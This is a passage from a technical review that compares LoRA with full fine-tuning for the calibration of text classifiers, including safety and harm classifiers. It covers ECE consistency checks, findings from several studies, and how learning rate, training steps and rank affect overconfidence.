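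Rare harm also reduces the effective size of the test set. If a model flags 1% of 10,000 test messages, the company has only 100 messages for measuring calibration on flagged messages, and the standard error is again three points or more. The company can label extra high-scoring messages, provided it weights them back to their natural share when it computes averages over all messages.

### A check on published figures

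ECE can never be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Overall accuracy and mean confidence are weighted averages of the figures in each bin, so

|accuracy − mean confidence| = |Σₘ (nₘ/N) × (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)| ≤ Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ| = ECE

The inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The two sides are equal only if all the nonzero bin gaps have the same sign.

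In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) give all three figures for T5, a language model they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained it on the MNLI dataset. HANS and ANLI are shifted test sets for the same task. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference | ECE |
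|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | No correction | 86.50 | 94.85 | 8.35 | 8.35 |
| MNLI | Temperature scaling | 86.50 | 89.22 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| MNLI | Label smoothing | 86.19 | 85.53 | −0.66 | 3.41 |
| HANS | No correction | 55.06 | 92.36 | 37.30 | 37.30 |
| ANLI | No correction | 31.31 | 85.58 | 54.27 | 54.27 |
| ANLI | Temperature scaling | 31.31 | 75.48 | 44.17 | 44.17 |

Every row passes the check. Without correction, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy equals the ECE, so practically all the error is overconfidence. Label smoothing, which trains the model on targets slightly below certainty, leaves mean confidence close to accuracy but an ECE of 3.41, so some bins must be overconfident and others underconfident.

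If a paper's ECE is smaller than the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence by more than rounding, the paper contains an error or omits a detail of its method. The figures may come from different test items, or the researchers may have used bin centres instead of mean confidences, or a debiased estimator. Averaging over seeds can't explain the discrepancy, because the inequality also holds for averages. The difference also gives a minimum ECE for papers that report accuracy and mean confidence but no ECE. For harm scores, the equivalent check is to compare the mean score with the share of messages that are harmful.

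### Confidence on wrong predictions

Chen and colleagues also report average confidence on wrong predictions. For T5 on MNLI it was 84%, compared with 97% on correct ones. This matters to a company that accepts confident labels without review, because nobody would catch the confident errors.

However, it is not a measure of calibration. Chen and colleagues expect a calibrated model to have low confidence when it is wrong, but a calibrated model that is 90% accurate and always has a confidence of 0.9 is just as confident when it is wrong. For a calibrated model with confidence c, the expected value is

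average of c(1 − c) / average of (1 − c)

A calibrated model with confidence 0.99 on half its predictions and 0.81 on the other half would also be 90% accurate, but its average confidence on errors would be about 0.82. It does better because its confidence helps identify the errors. The measure therefore mixes calibration with ranking. Comparing the observed value with the value from this formula shows how much of it comes from miscalibration.

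Average confidence on errors can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model makes five errors with confidence 0.6 and five with confidence 0.95, an average of 0.775. A better model that corrects the first five and leaves the others unchanged has an average of 0.95. The measure can also improve just because all confidences fall. Temperature scaling lowered T5's confidence on errors by ten points, but it also lowered its confidence on correct predictions by five. Anyone using this measure to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning should therefore also report average confidence on correct predictions and the number of errors.

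### What a fair comparison requires

Good measurement doesn't help if one of the models was trained badly. The most important setting is the learning rate. At conventional rates, Alderete and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of their encoder was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than LoRA. When they searched the same number of rates for each method, LoRA was 0.4 points ahead. LoRA was also more sensitive to the rate, with a validation accuracy of 68% at five times the conventional rate, compared with 83% for full fine-tuning. They did not measure calibration, but a calibration study at the conventional rates would have compared a poorly tuned LoRA model with a well-tuned alternative.

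Setting LoRA's learning rate at a fixed multiple of the other method's doesn't solve this. The best rates in that search differed by a factor of ten, but *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a typical factor of about 33 for generative Llama and Qwen models. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 studies of LoRA methods and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it themselves for LoRA and nine variants, the methods' best results were within 1–2% of each other.

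Tuning the learning rate for accuracy can leave calibration undetermined. In the search by Alderete and colleagues, LoRA's validation accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9% over a fourfold range of learning rates, but the model's confidence could vary a good deal over such a range. Researchers should choose the rate by validation NLL, or report calibration at several rates that are nearly tied in accuracy.

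The models should also have similar accuracy or loss when compared. Otherwise LoRA might look better calibrated only because it has fitted the data less closely and its confidence does not yet exceed its accuracy. The models are unlikely to match exactly on their own. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation NLL in all 72 matched comparisons, although LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Plotting ECE against accuracy at several points during training lets readers compare the methods at the same accuracy. If researchers report only one point per model, they should use the same stopping rule for both, such as the lowest validation NLL.

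Several seeds are necessary because one lucky run can decide the result. Alderete and colleagues estimate the smallest difference a study would usually detect as roughly 2.8 × σ × √(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of seeds per method. If σ is 0.01 for ECE, about typical of the results Trojan and Gebala report, a study with three seeds per method would usually detect a difference of about 0.023, and one with fifteen would detect about 0.010. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the methods are equal. To claim that, researchers should decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin.

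Both models need the same kind of classification layer, either a new head or a set of label words. Otherwise, a difference caused by the layer could be mistaken for an effect of LoRA. Both models need testing on shifted data as well as on data like the training set. T5's ECE was 8 points on MNLI and 54 on ANLI, so a lead of a point or two in domain is weak evidence about which model is better calibrated on shifted data.

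Finally, researchers should report results before and after temperature scaling, with a separate temperature for each model. If the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning disappears, the models differed mainly in the size of their logits, which a developer can correct with a single number. If the difference remains, something else caused it, and the choice of training method matters more. Researchers should make this comparison on the shifted data too, because temperature scaling cut T5's ECE by two-thirds on MNLI but by less than a fifth on ANLI.

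## LoRA against full fine-tuning in direct comparisons

At least seven studies have trained the same models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning and compared the resulting scores. Four measured the calibration of classifiers, one measured only how well its classifiers rank unsafe prompts, and two looked at confidence in written answers. On unseen data, LoRA had the lower ECE more often than not, usually by one to four percentage points, but it was clearly worse on one task. None of the studies meets all the conditions for a fair comparison, and the largest reported difference probably comes from training data.

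### Encoders on standard language tasks

Most of the evidence in LoRA's favour comes from He and colleagues, who were testing their idea that preserving pre-trained features protects calibration. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and which sentence best continues a description (SWAG). They tested each model on new items from the same dataset and on a shifted dataset for the same task (MNLI, TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG, respectively). They ran each method five times and measured ECE with ten bins, without correcting the scores first.

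LoRA had a lower ECE than full fine-tuning on five of the six test sets. Its ECE was 1.28 percentage points on SNLI, compared with 2.21 for full fine-tuning, 1.05 on QQP, compared with 2.44, and 1.70 on MNLI, compared with 4.06. The exception was SWAG, where the ECE was 5.12 for LoRA and 1.38 for full fine-tuning. All six differences are at least three times the standard deviation between runs, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain them.

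LoRA was also less accurate, by 2.0 points on SNLI, 2.7 on QQP and 4.0 on SWAG. Lower accuracy doesn't by itself reduce an overconfident model's ECE, because the gap between confidence and accuracy widens if confidence stays the same. If all the calibration error on SNLI was overconfidence, mean confidence was about 94.1% with full fine-tuning and 91.1% with LoRA, so it fell by three points while accuracy fell by two. Someone choosing between these two models might still prefer the more accurate one, despite its slightly inflated scores. NLL or the Brier score would help settle which model gave better probabilities overall, but He and colleagues report only accuracy and ECE.

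Other results in the study suggest that better calibration doesn't require such a large loss of accuracy. Adapters, small layers inserted between frozen ones, were only 0.6 points less accurate than full fine-tuning on SNLI and 1.1 points on QQP, and their ECEs of 1.32 and 1.37 were close to LoRA's. A more serious weakness is that He and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for LoRA and the other PEFT methods but ran full fine-tuning at a software library's default settings. Tuning full fine-tuning as well might have closed part of the calibration gap.

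The SWAG result is hard to explain because ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If LoRA lowered confidence everywhere, it could have made the model underconfident on SWAG and less overconfident on HellaSWAG, where LoRA's ECE was half that of full fine-tuning (4.38 compared with 8.80). But adapters had a higher ECE than full fine-tuning on both SWAG (3.25) and HellaSWAG (11.13), which doesn't fit a general fall in confidence. Reporting mean confidence alongside accuracy would have resolved this.

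The study is stronger evidence for preserving pre-trained features than for LoRA in particular. Two other methods had a lower ECE than full fine-tuning on all six test sets, including SWAG. One lets every weight change but penalises its distance from its pre-trained value. The other keeps training the model to fill in hidden words while it learns the new task, and on SNLI it reached an ECE of 0.67 with the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. So a developer can preserve features without freezing any weights, and doing so may work better.

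He et al. tested the QQP-trained models on very unfamiliar text, Wikipedia passages that contain no pair of questions to compare. After three passes through the training data, the fully fine-tuned model's average confidence on these passages was nearly 100%. LoRA and the other PEFT methods reduced this overconfidence only slightly.

Trojan and Gebala compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and found mixed results. LoRA had the lower ECE on CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical (12.0 against 13.6), and on QNLI, which tests whether a passage answers a question (3.6 against 7.2). It also did better on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases (8.8 against 11.1), and they report an improvement on MNLI. Full fine-tuning had the lower ECE on SST-2, a sentiment test (3.5 against 4.6), and on RTE, a small entailment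 dataset (10.4 against 12.4). They claim in their abstract that LoRA "consistently achieves calibration parity" with full fine-tuning and does better on some tasks, but they conclude more accurately in their discussion that the effect depends on the task.

Only the QNLI difference is clear, and it favours LoRA. The other four could be due to chance. Trojan and Gebala averaged their later experiments over three seeds. If they also used three here, the QNLI difference is more than five standard errors, and none of the others is larger than about 1.5.

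Full fine-tuning produced extreme overconfidence on QNLI, where the models must have been almost certain about nearly every prediction. They got 7.36% of the items wrong, with an ECE of 7.2 points and a Brier score of 0.145. A model with the same error rate that gave every prediction a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of 7.36 points and a Brier score of 0.147. On the Brier scale that Trojan and Gebala use, each of its wrong answers would add 2 and each right answer nothing. LoRA had a Brier score of 0.114 and slightly higher accuracy, at 93.07%. This is better evidence for LoRA than anything in the SNLI comparison, because LoRA was better calibrated without losing accuracy.

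However, LoRA doesn't reliably prevent this overconfidence. On SST-2, it misclassified 5.01% of items and had an ECE of 4.6 points, so it was nearly as overconfident as a model with that accuracy can be.

The caption of the results table names RoBERTa-large, but these figures seem more likely to describe RoBERTa-base. The paper reports a hidden size of 768 in all experiments, which matches RoBERTa-base and not RoBERTa-large (1,024), and the LoRA figures for CoLA and SST-2 reappear in the table for those experiments.

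Trojan and Gebala also tried to improve on LoRA with a hyper-network, a second small network that generates the LoRA matrices for all layers. One version generates both A and B, while the other generates only B and keeps A frozen at random values, which leaves the model less freedom to fit its training data. They built the hyper-network both as a small transformer and as a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP).

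| Adapter | CoLA score | CoLA ECE | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 63.9 | 12.0 | 95.0 | 4.6 |
| Transformer, A generated | 64.4 | 11.9 | 94.8 | 4.0 |
| Transformer, A frozen | 60.7 | 10.0 | 94.6 | 2.8 |
| MLP, A generated | 63.5 | 11.6 | 94.8 | 3.7 |
| MLP, A frozen | 48.3 | 13.0 | 92.9 | 4.7 |

The CoLA score is a correlation between predicted and true labels, multiplied by 100. With the transformer, freezing A reduced ECE on both tasks but lowered the CoLA score by nearly four points. With the MLP, freezing A made both ECE and the task scores worse. The abstract calls freezing A a powerful regularizer, but it reduced ECE with only one of the two designs. The experiment also did not include plain LoRA with a frozen A, so it can't show whether freezing A would help without the hyper-network.

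### A low ECE that probably comes from training data

Steele reports a far larger difference, in favour of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-base trained on SNLI with a single seed, ECE was 1.8 points with full fine-tuning and about 15 with LoRA. These figures would be strong evidence that LoRA damages calibration if they were measured on new data.

They cannot describe the validation data, though, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and Steele gives both figures for the same seed.

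| Method | Mean confidence | Validation accuracy | Smallest possible ECE | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.667 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.80 | 0.607 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.76 | 0.541 | 21.9 | 15.2 |

All three reported ECEs are below the minimum. The appendix doesn't include their data source, but they were probably computed on the training examples, because Steele tracked the losses of those examples throughout. A mean confidence of 0.96 and an ECE of 1.8 points imply an accuracy between 94% and 98%. That range is plausible for examples the model has already trained on, but too high for the validation items, a third of which the model gets wrong.

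If the models were about as confident on the validation items, the order would reverse and full fine-tuning would be the worst calibrated of the three. Models are usually somewhat less confident on items they haven't seen, so the true gap can't be calculated from these figures. The reported ECEs are weak evidence of how either method behaves on new text.

Steele mainly studied the loss on the items that human labellers disagreed about most. This loss rose under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning. In one test with LoRA, the average loss on these items rose by 0.17, equivalent to the probability of the majority label falling from 0.33 to 0.28, even though the model was training on them.

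Steele's preferred explanation is that LoRA at low rank has too few trainable directions to adjust the model's answers on clear-cut and disputed items separately, so changes that help with the clear-cut items also affect the disputed ones. Steele compared the two groups' gradients, the directions in which each group's loss would push the weights. Their similarity fell from about 0.95 to 0.25 under full fine-tuning, which suggests that the model learned to treat the groups differently, but it stayed near 0.80 under LoRA. Unreliable majority labels don't seem to be the cause, because the loss rose just as much (0.176) when Steele trained on the full spread of 100 human labels.

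Steele also points out that (IA)³, another PEFT method, didn't produce the rise. But (IA)³ learned much less. It reduced the loss on clear-cut items by only 0.154, compared with 0.586 for LoRA at rank 4, so it may not have changed the model enough for the problem to appear.

Steele argues that poor calibration can't be the main reason for the rising loss, because full fine-tuning gave more extreme probabilities and its loss still fell. This argument has a gap because the losses come from training items. A model that can change every weight can memorise the recorded label of a disputed item, which reduces its loss on that item without making it any better at judging similar ones. Memorisation could also explain the difference in ECE. At rank 4, LoRA's ECE was 28.9 on disputed items and 5.5 on clear-cut ones, while full fine-tuning's was 4.5 and 1.3. The study supports the expectation that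 LoRA fits borderline training cases less closely, but it doesn't show that LoRA's scores are less trustworthy on new borderline cases.

### Hate speech and unsafe prompts

Ding and colleagues studied hate speech detection, a task closer to content moderation, to test whether LoRA makes models less fair across social groups. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, both released in 2023, and also trained two vision models to classify faces. LoRA matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning on these tasks, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the SNLI and QQP results. For hate speech, they used a classification head, which avoids the strong bias toward particular answer words that they found when the language models answered in text.

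They found that the two methods had comparable ECEs, both overall and for the groups with the worst calibration, and that neither was consistently better. LoRA's scores were more often below 0.1 or above 0.9, which they interpret as a sign of overconfidence. Extreme scores alone don't show overconfidence, because a detector that scores every post either 0.05 or 0.95 is calibrated if it is right 95% of the time at each score. But ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so the two methods could have similar ECEs even if one is overconfident and the other underconfident.

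The test sets were also too small to detect modest differences. The part of the dataset about religion has 6,081 posts, and Ding and colleagues kept a random 20% for testing, or about 1,200. Results for a single religious group come from far fewer. A gap of two points, which is typical of the encoder studies, could easily go unnoticed, so the "comparable" results rule out only a large difference.

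Alderete and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but theirs is the only one of the seven studies that deals with prompt safety. When their encoder and generative model both had a classification head, full fine-tuning ranked prompts better than LoRA in every safety test. On prompts similar to the training data, the encoder's ROC-AUC was 0.915 with LoRA and 0.927 with full fine-tuning. On WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes many jailbreaks, the scores were 0.707 and 0.773. Across both models and four test sets, full fine-tuning led by 0.011 to 0.066.

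These rankings come from models trained at the conventional learning rates. The encoder's accuracy gap disappeared after tuning, so some of the ranking gap might too.

In the same experiment, scores on unfamiliar text could vary widely between random seeds. Alderete and colleagues gave the classifiers 15,000 harmless prompts that look harmful and counted how many the models labelled unsafe, which with two labels means a score above 0.5. Over 15 seeds, the LoRA encoder flagged an average of 37.9%, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points. Full fine-tuning flagged 27.1%, with a standard deviation of 8.8. Two LoRA encoders that differ only in their random seed could plausibly flag 20% and 55% of the same prompts. The generative model was about equally unstable under both methods, with standard deviations of 15.5 and 15.0. For a company that keeps the same threshold after retraining, this variation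 may matter more than the average difference between the methods.

### Confidence in written answers

A model that writes an answer in full doesn't produce a single score for it, so researchers often calculate one from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Two 2026 studies compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on such scores and reached different conclusions about whether fine-tuning makes the scores more useful.

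Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, used LoRA to fine-tune models with 7 to 9 billion weights to answer questions about a collection of documents. Their confidence score, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, was a poor predictor of whether the answer was right. To test whether LoRA had caused this by training the models too little, they repeated the training with full fine-tuning, using three seeds for each combination of model and dataset.

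Full fine-tuning didn't improve on LoRA. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.190 with LoRA and between 0.173 and 0.198 across the three fully fine-tuned runs. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same technical documents, it was 0.120 with LoRA and between 0.072 and 0.081 with full fine-tuning. Correcting the prompt template lowered the LoRA figure to 0.088. ECE was above 50 points for every fully fine-tuned combination.

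Two further comparisons in the study are between full fine-tuning and the original model without fine-tuning, because an automatic check on general ability had cancelled the LoRA training at its first evaluation. These were Mistral-7B on the technical documents and Llama on encyclopedia articles. In both cases, confidence tracked correctness less well after full fine-tuning, but these results aren't evidence about LoRA.

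The high ECEs are less alarming than they look. Lee and colleagues point out that their confidence score doesn't estimate the chance that an answer is right. It can be high for the wording of an answer whose facts are wrong. The models answered without access to the documents and were right on only 6% to 8% of questions, and LoRA had barely improved them. Full fine-tuning used one untuned learning rate and left Mistral much worse than before. The study shows that updating all the weights doesn't automatically give a model useful confidence scores, but it is weak evidence about classifiers that have learned their task well.

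Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Updates, Big Doubts* that both methods improved most confidence signals. They fine-tuned two models with 3 billion weights and one with 7 billion on each of three question-answering datasets, for nine combinations. They measured ROC-AUC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. They included DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and applies the low-rank change to the direction.

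For the simplest score, the probability of the whole answer, the average ROC-AUC over the nine combinations works out as follows.

| Method | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.728 |
| LoRA | 0.796 |
| DoRA | 0.797 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.812 |

DoRA did better than LoRA in five of the nine combinations and worse in four, with no sign of a consistent difference. Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA in seven, by up to 0.050, and worse in two, by up to 0.037. Hu and colleagues decline to rank the methods because they tried only one configuration of full fine-tuning for each combination. These figures also come from a single seed. Full fine-tuning's accuracy was always within 0.4 points of the best PEFT method's.

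Not every signal improved. Under full fine-tuning, the average uncertainty per token became a worse guide to errors in three of the nine combinations. Hu and colleagues link the gains in the PEFT models to more uniform answers, whose length varied less from one sample to the next. Asking the original model for short answers didn't have the same effect. If uniform answers are the reason, the gain may not carry over to a safety classifier that only writes "safe" or "unsafe", because its answers have almost no variation to remove.

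Hu and colleagues measured ranking only, so these results don't show whether either method improved calibration.

### The results side by side

The table starts with the calibration results, including ECE in percentage points (lower is better), and ends with the ranking measures (higher is better).

| Study | Model and test data | Measure | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
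| He and colleagues | RoBERTa-base, SNLI | ECE | 1.28 | 2.21 | LoRA |
| | MNLI (shifted) | ECE | 1.70 | 4.06 | LoRA |
| | QQP | ECE | 1.05 | 2.44 | LoRA |
| | TwitterPPDB (shifted) | ECE | 8.55 | 10.09 | LoRA |
| | SWAG | ECE | 5.12 | 1.38 | Full |
| | HellaSWAG (shifted) | ECE | 4.38 | 8.80 | LoRA |
| Trojan and Gebala | RoBERTa, QNLI | ECE | 3.6 | 7.2 | LoRA |
| | CoLA | ECE | 12.0 | 13.6 | LoRA, may be luck |
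| | MRPC | ECE | 8.8 | 11.1 | LoRA, may be luck |
| | SST-2 | ECE | 4.6 | 3.5 | Full, may be luck |
| | RTE | ECE | 12.4 | 10.4 | Full, may be luck |
| Ding and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, hate speech | ECE | Comparable | Comparable | Neither |
| Steele | RoBERTa-base, SNLI, probably training items | ECE | 14.9 to 15.2 | 1.8 | Not usable |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, written answers | ECE | 52.2 | Above 50 | Unclear |
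| | Same | Ranking (correlation) | 0.190 | 0.173 to 0.198 | Neither |
| Alderete and colleagues | 400M encoder, unsafe prompts | Ranking (ROC-AUC) | 0.915 | 0.927 | Full |
| | 400M encoder, WildJailbreak (shifted) | Ranking (ROC-AUC) | 0.707 | 0.773 | Full |
| Hu and colleagues | 3B to 7B models, written answers | Ranking (ROC-AUC) | 0.796 | 0.812 | Full, may be luck |

The first eleven rows are numerical comparisons of classifiers on data they hadn't trained on. LoRA had the lower ECE in eight of them, and the median difference was about 1.5 points in its favour. The differences ranged from 4.4 points in LoRA's favour on HellaSWAG to 3.7 points against it on SWAG. Seven of the differences are clearly larger than the variation between runs, and LoRA had the lower ECE in six of them. However, five of these six results come from one study that tuned the learning rate for LoRA but not for full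 fine-tuning, which makes them weaker evidence for LoRA.

LoRA had a lower ECE than full fine-tuning on all three shifted test sets with a reported ECE, by 1.5 to 4.4 points. But the shift often had a larger effect than the choice of method. When the models trained on QQP were tested on TwitterPPDB, ECE rose by 7.5 points with LoRA, almost as much as the 7.7 points with full fine-tuning.

Unlike the calibration results, the ranking results lean towards full fine-tuning, but the two don't contradict each other. Full fine-tuning's lead is small on familiar prompts and in written answers, and larger on WildJailbreak, where the models had an untuned learning rate.

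Every usable ECE figure for a classifier in the table comes from RoBERTa, an encoder released in 2019, and none comes from a safety task. None of the seven studies tested QLoRA, which saves more memory than LoRA by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. For a current small model that screens prompts or messages, it is reasonable to expect LoRA's ECE to differ from that of full fine-tuning by a few points in either direction, so the developer would have to measure it.

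## Training settings that make a classifier overconfident or underconfident

The direct comparisons disagree partly because neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning produces a fixed level of confidence. With both, confidence depends on how far apart training pushes the logits, which the developer controls through settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

### Why training keeps raising confidence

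With two labels, an item's margin m is the logit of its correct label minus the logit of the other. A positive margin means that the model labels the item correctly. The softmax gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so the item adds this much to the NLL:

loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The loss is 0.313 at a margin of 1 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, and it never reaches zero. The size of its slope at margin m is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is the probability the model still assigns to the wrong label. Training therefore keeps widening an item's margin long after the model labels it correctly, though the gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

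New data includes items that the model gets wrong. Suppose it labels a share a of held-out items correctly and is equally confident about all of them, so that right answers have a margin of m and wrong ones −m. The average loss is

NLL = a × log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (1 − a) × log(1 + eᵐ) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (1 − a) × m

The first term falls as m grows and the second rises. They balance where 1/(1 + eᵐ) = 1 − a, which gives m = ln(a/(1 − a)). If the classifier gets 90% of the items right, the best margin is ln 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to a confidence of exactly 0.9.

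| Margin | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Loss on a correct item | Held-out NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.169 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.953 | +0.053 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.993 | +0.093 | 0.0067 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | +0.100 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

Accuracy is 90% in every row, so it can't show which margin is best.

The same formula applies to the training data. If the model gets 99% of its training items right, the best shared margin for those items is ln 99, or about 4.6, which gives a confidence of 0.99. The model is then calibrated on its training data but overconfident by nine points on new messages. In this simple picture, overconfidence comes from the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new data, once training has run long enough for the margins to reach their best value. A model that stops training too early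 can be underconfident, as in the first row.

### Under-fitted and over-fitted models

Chen and colleagues varied the amount of training and the number of trainable weights in T5-base and RoBERTa-base, and tracked accuracy and confidence. In what they call the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise but at different speeds, so ECE can rise or fall. In the over-fitted state, accuracy hardly changes while confidence keeps rising, and ECE rises with it.

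In one of these experiments, they froze the model and trained adapters with bottleneck widths from 1 to 1,024. Wider adapters were more confident and had a higher ECE, but were not substantially more accurate. They also trained soft prompts, which are vectors added to the input. As the number of vectors grew from 1 to 50, accuracy and confidence rose at nearly the same rate and ECE fell, so these models were still under-fitted.

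They also fully fine-tuned both models to detect toxic comments, and both were clearly overconfident. T5 had a mean confidence of 94.2% and an accuracy of 86.1%, and RoBERTa had 98.2% and 86.9%. They report an ECE of 10.1 points for RoBERTa, but ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 11.3 points here. At least one of those figures must be slightly off, though not by enough to change the conclusion.

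Although Chen and colleagues didn't test LoRA, their adapter results suggest that freezing the pre-trained weights doesn't prevent overconfidence. A LoRA classifier with enough rank, enough steps and a suitable learning rate should over-fit much as an adapter does. If any of these is too low, it should stay under-fitted. Whether LoRA looks better or worse calibrated than full fine-tuning would then depend on how closely each had fitted the training data when training stopped. Trojan and Gebala's results are consistent with this, since both methods produced predictions close to 0 and 1 and the better-calibrated method varied by task.

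### Training steps and the size of the training set

More training steps widen the margins and raise confidence under both methods. LoRA learns more slowly at first because its matrix B starts at zero, so early changes to A have almost no effect on the model. As B grows, changes to A have more effect. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes this as an effective learning rate that increases during the run. A short LoRA run is therefore more likely to end while confidence is still too low.

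Shrinking the training set has the opposite effect, because the model sees each example more often. A run of 1,000 steps with 32 messages per step makes about three passes through a set of 10,000 messages, but 32 passes through a set of 1,000. With that many passes, the model can memorise individual labels, which raises training accuracy without helping on new messages. If the developer keeps the number of passes fixed, a larger dataset means more steps. Chen and colleagues found that RoBERTa's confidence rose continually with more examples, while T5's dropped at first. Extra data also improves accuracy, so the effect on calibration depends on whether confidence or accuracy rises faster.

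LoRA's small number of weights may still be enough to memorise a classifier's training labels, because the labels contain very little information. Thinking Machines cites earlier research that found networks can store about two bits per weight. By that estimate, the 294,912 LoRA weights in the RoBERTa-base example could hold roughly 590,000 bits, while 10,000 harmful-or-safe labels contain at most 10,000 bits.

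A classifier with enough weights to memorise its training examples may not memorise them. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, trained a small image classifier on 5,000 examples. Its classification head alone had 19,300 weights, yet training accuracy didn't reach 99% until the LoRA rank was between 16 and 24. A developer should therefore check for memorisation by measuring training accuracy, not by counting weights.

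Very large datasets can exceed LoRA's capacity. In Thinking Machines' experiments on written answers, low-rank runs kept pace with full fine-tuning for a while and then learned more slowly. A classifier that reached this limit would probably be less accurate, and its confidence would probably grow more slowly.

### Learning rate

The learning rate deserves the most attention, because LoRA generally needs a higher one than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines tuned the rate separately for each method, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and ranks from 1 to 512, and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A formula fitted to results from 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, preliminary evidence suggested a ratio of about 15, which makes sense if LoRA starts slowly. At their best rates, the two methods reached about the same loss on small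 and medium-sized datasets.

Nobody has fully explained the factor of ten. Thinking Machines derived a theoretical ratio equal to the size of the model's hidden state divided by 2α. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and their α of 32, this gives 64, which is far from the ratio they measured. The ratio of about 33 in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* also suggests that ten is only a starting point for a search.

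Developers who switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA often keep their old learning rate by mistake, according to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide for its users. Suppose the messaging company does this, and its new classifier ends training with small margins. If nearly all its harm scores fall between 0.3 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 sends almost nothing to the reviewers. The company might conclude that LoRA makes classifiers underconfident, even though a higher learning rate would have raised the scores. If it then set the rate too high, it might conclude that LoRA makes them overconfident.

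The shared learning rate in Steele's experiments, 0.00002, seems to have left LoRA badly under-trained. With rank 1, BERT scored 33.3% on held-out items, which is chance level for three labels. RoBERTa scored 44.6% with rank 1 and 60.1% with rank 32, compared with 66.7% for full fine-tuning. This is another reason not to attribute the study's low LoRA confidence to LoRA itself.

A learning rate that is too low reduces both accuracy and confidence, so the model is underconfident only if confidence falls more than accuracy. A rate that is somewhat too high makes the model overfit sooner, so overconfidence is more likely. If the rate is far above the best value, training becomes unstable and accuracy drops, as Alderete and colleagues saw at five times the conventional rate.

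Lee and colleagues compared LoRA with nine variants and traced the differences in their best learning rates to the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves more sharply, a smaller step is enough to overshoot. The best learning rate can therefore differ between LoRA variants, even on the same model and data.

None of these learning-rate studies measured a classifier's calibration. Log loss penalises badly calibrated probabilities, but Thinking Machines measured it only for tokens in written answers. The effect of the learning rate on a safety classifier's ECE is inferred from the margin argument and Chen and colleagues' experiments.

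### Rank and the α/r scale

Changing the rank can also change the size of the training steps. The product BA is a sum of r matrices, one for each column of B and the matching row of A. Thinking Machines explains that all r matrices are expected to change by the same amount at the first step. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so with a fixed α the first change to the model doesn't depend on the rank. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

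Many developers raise α along with the rank instead. If α is set to 2r, the scale α/r stays at 2 and the expected first change grows in proportion to the rank. At the same learning rate, the first steps at rank 32 are then eight times as large as at rank 4. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) likewise finds that the best learning rate is either roughly the same at every rank or inversely proportional to the rank, depending on the scale and the initial values. Steele set α to 2r, so the higher accuracy at higher ranks may partly reflect larger steps.

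A large scale can even remove LoRA's need for a higher learning rate. Ma used a scale of 1 at every rank. At rank 576, LoRA did best at the rate both methods had used, while full fine-tuning did better at a higher one. With α = 32, the scale at that rank would have been 0.056, about 18 times smaller.

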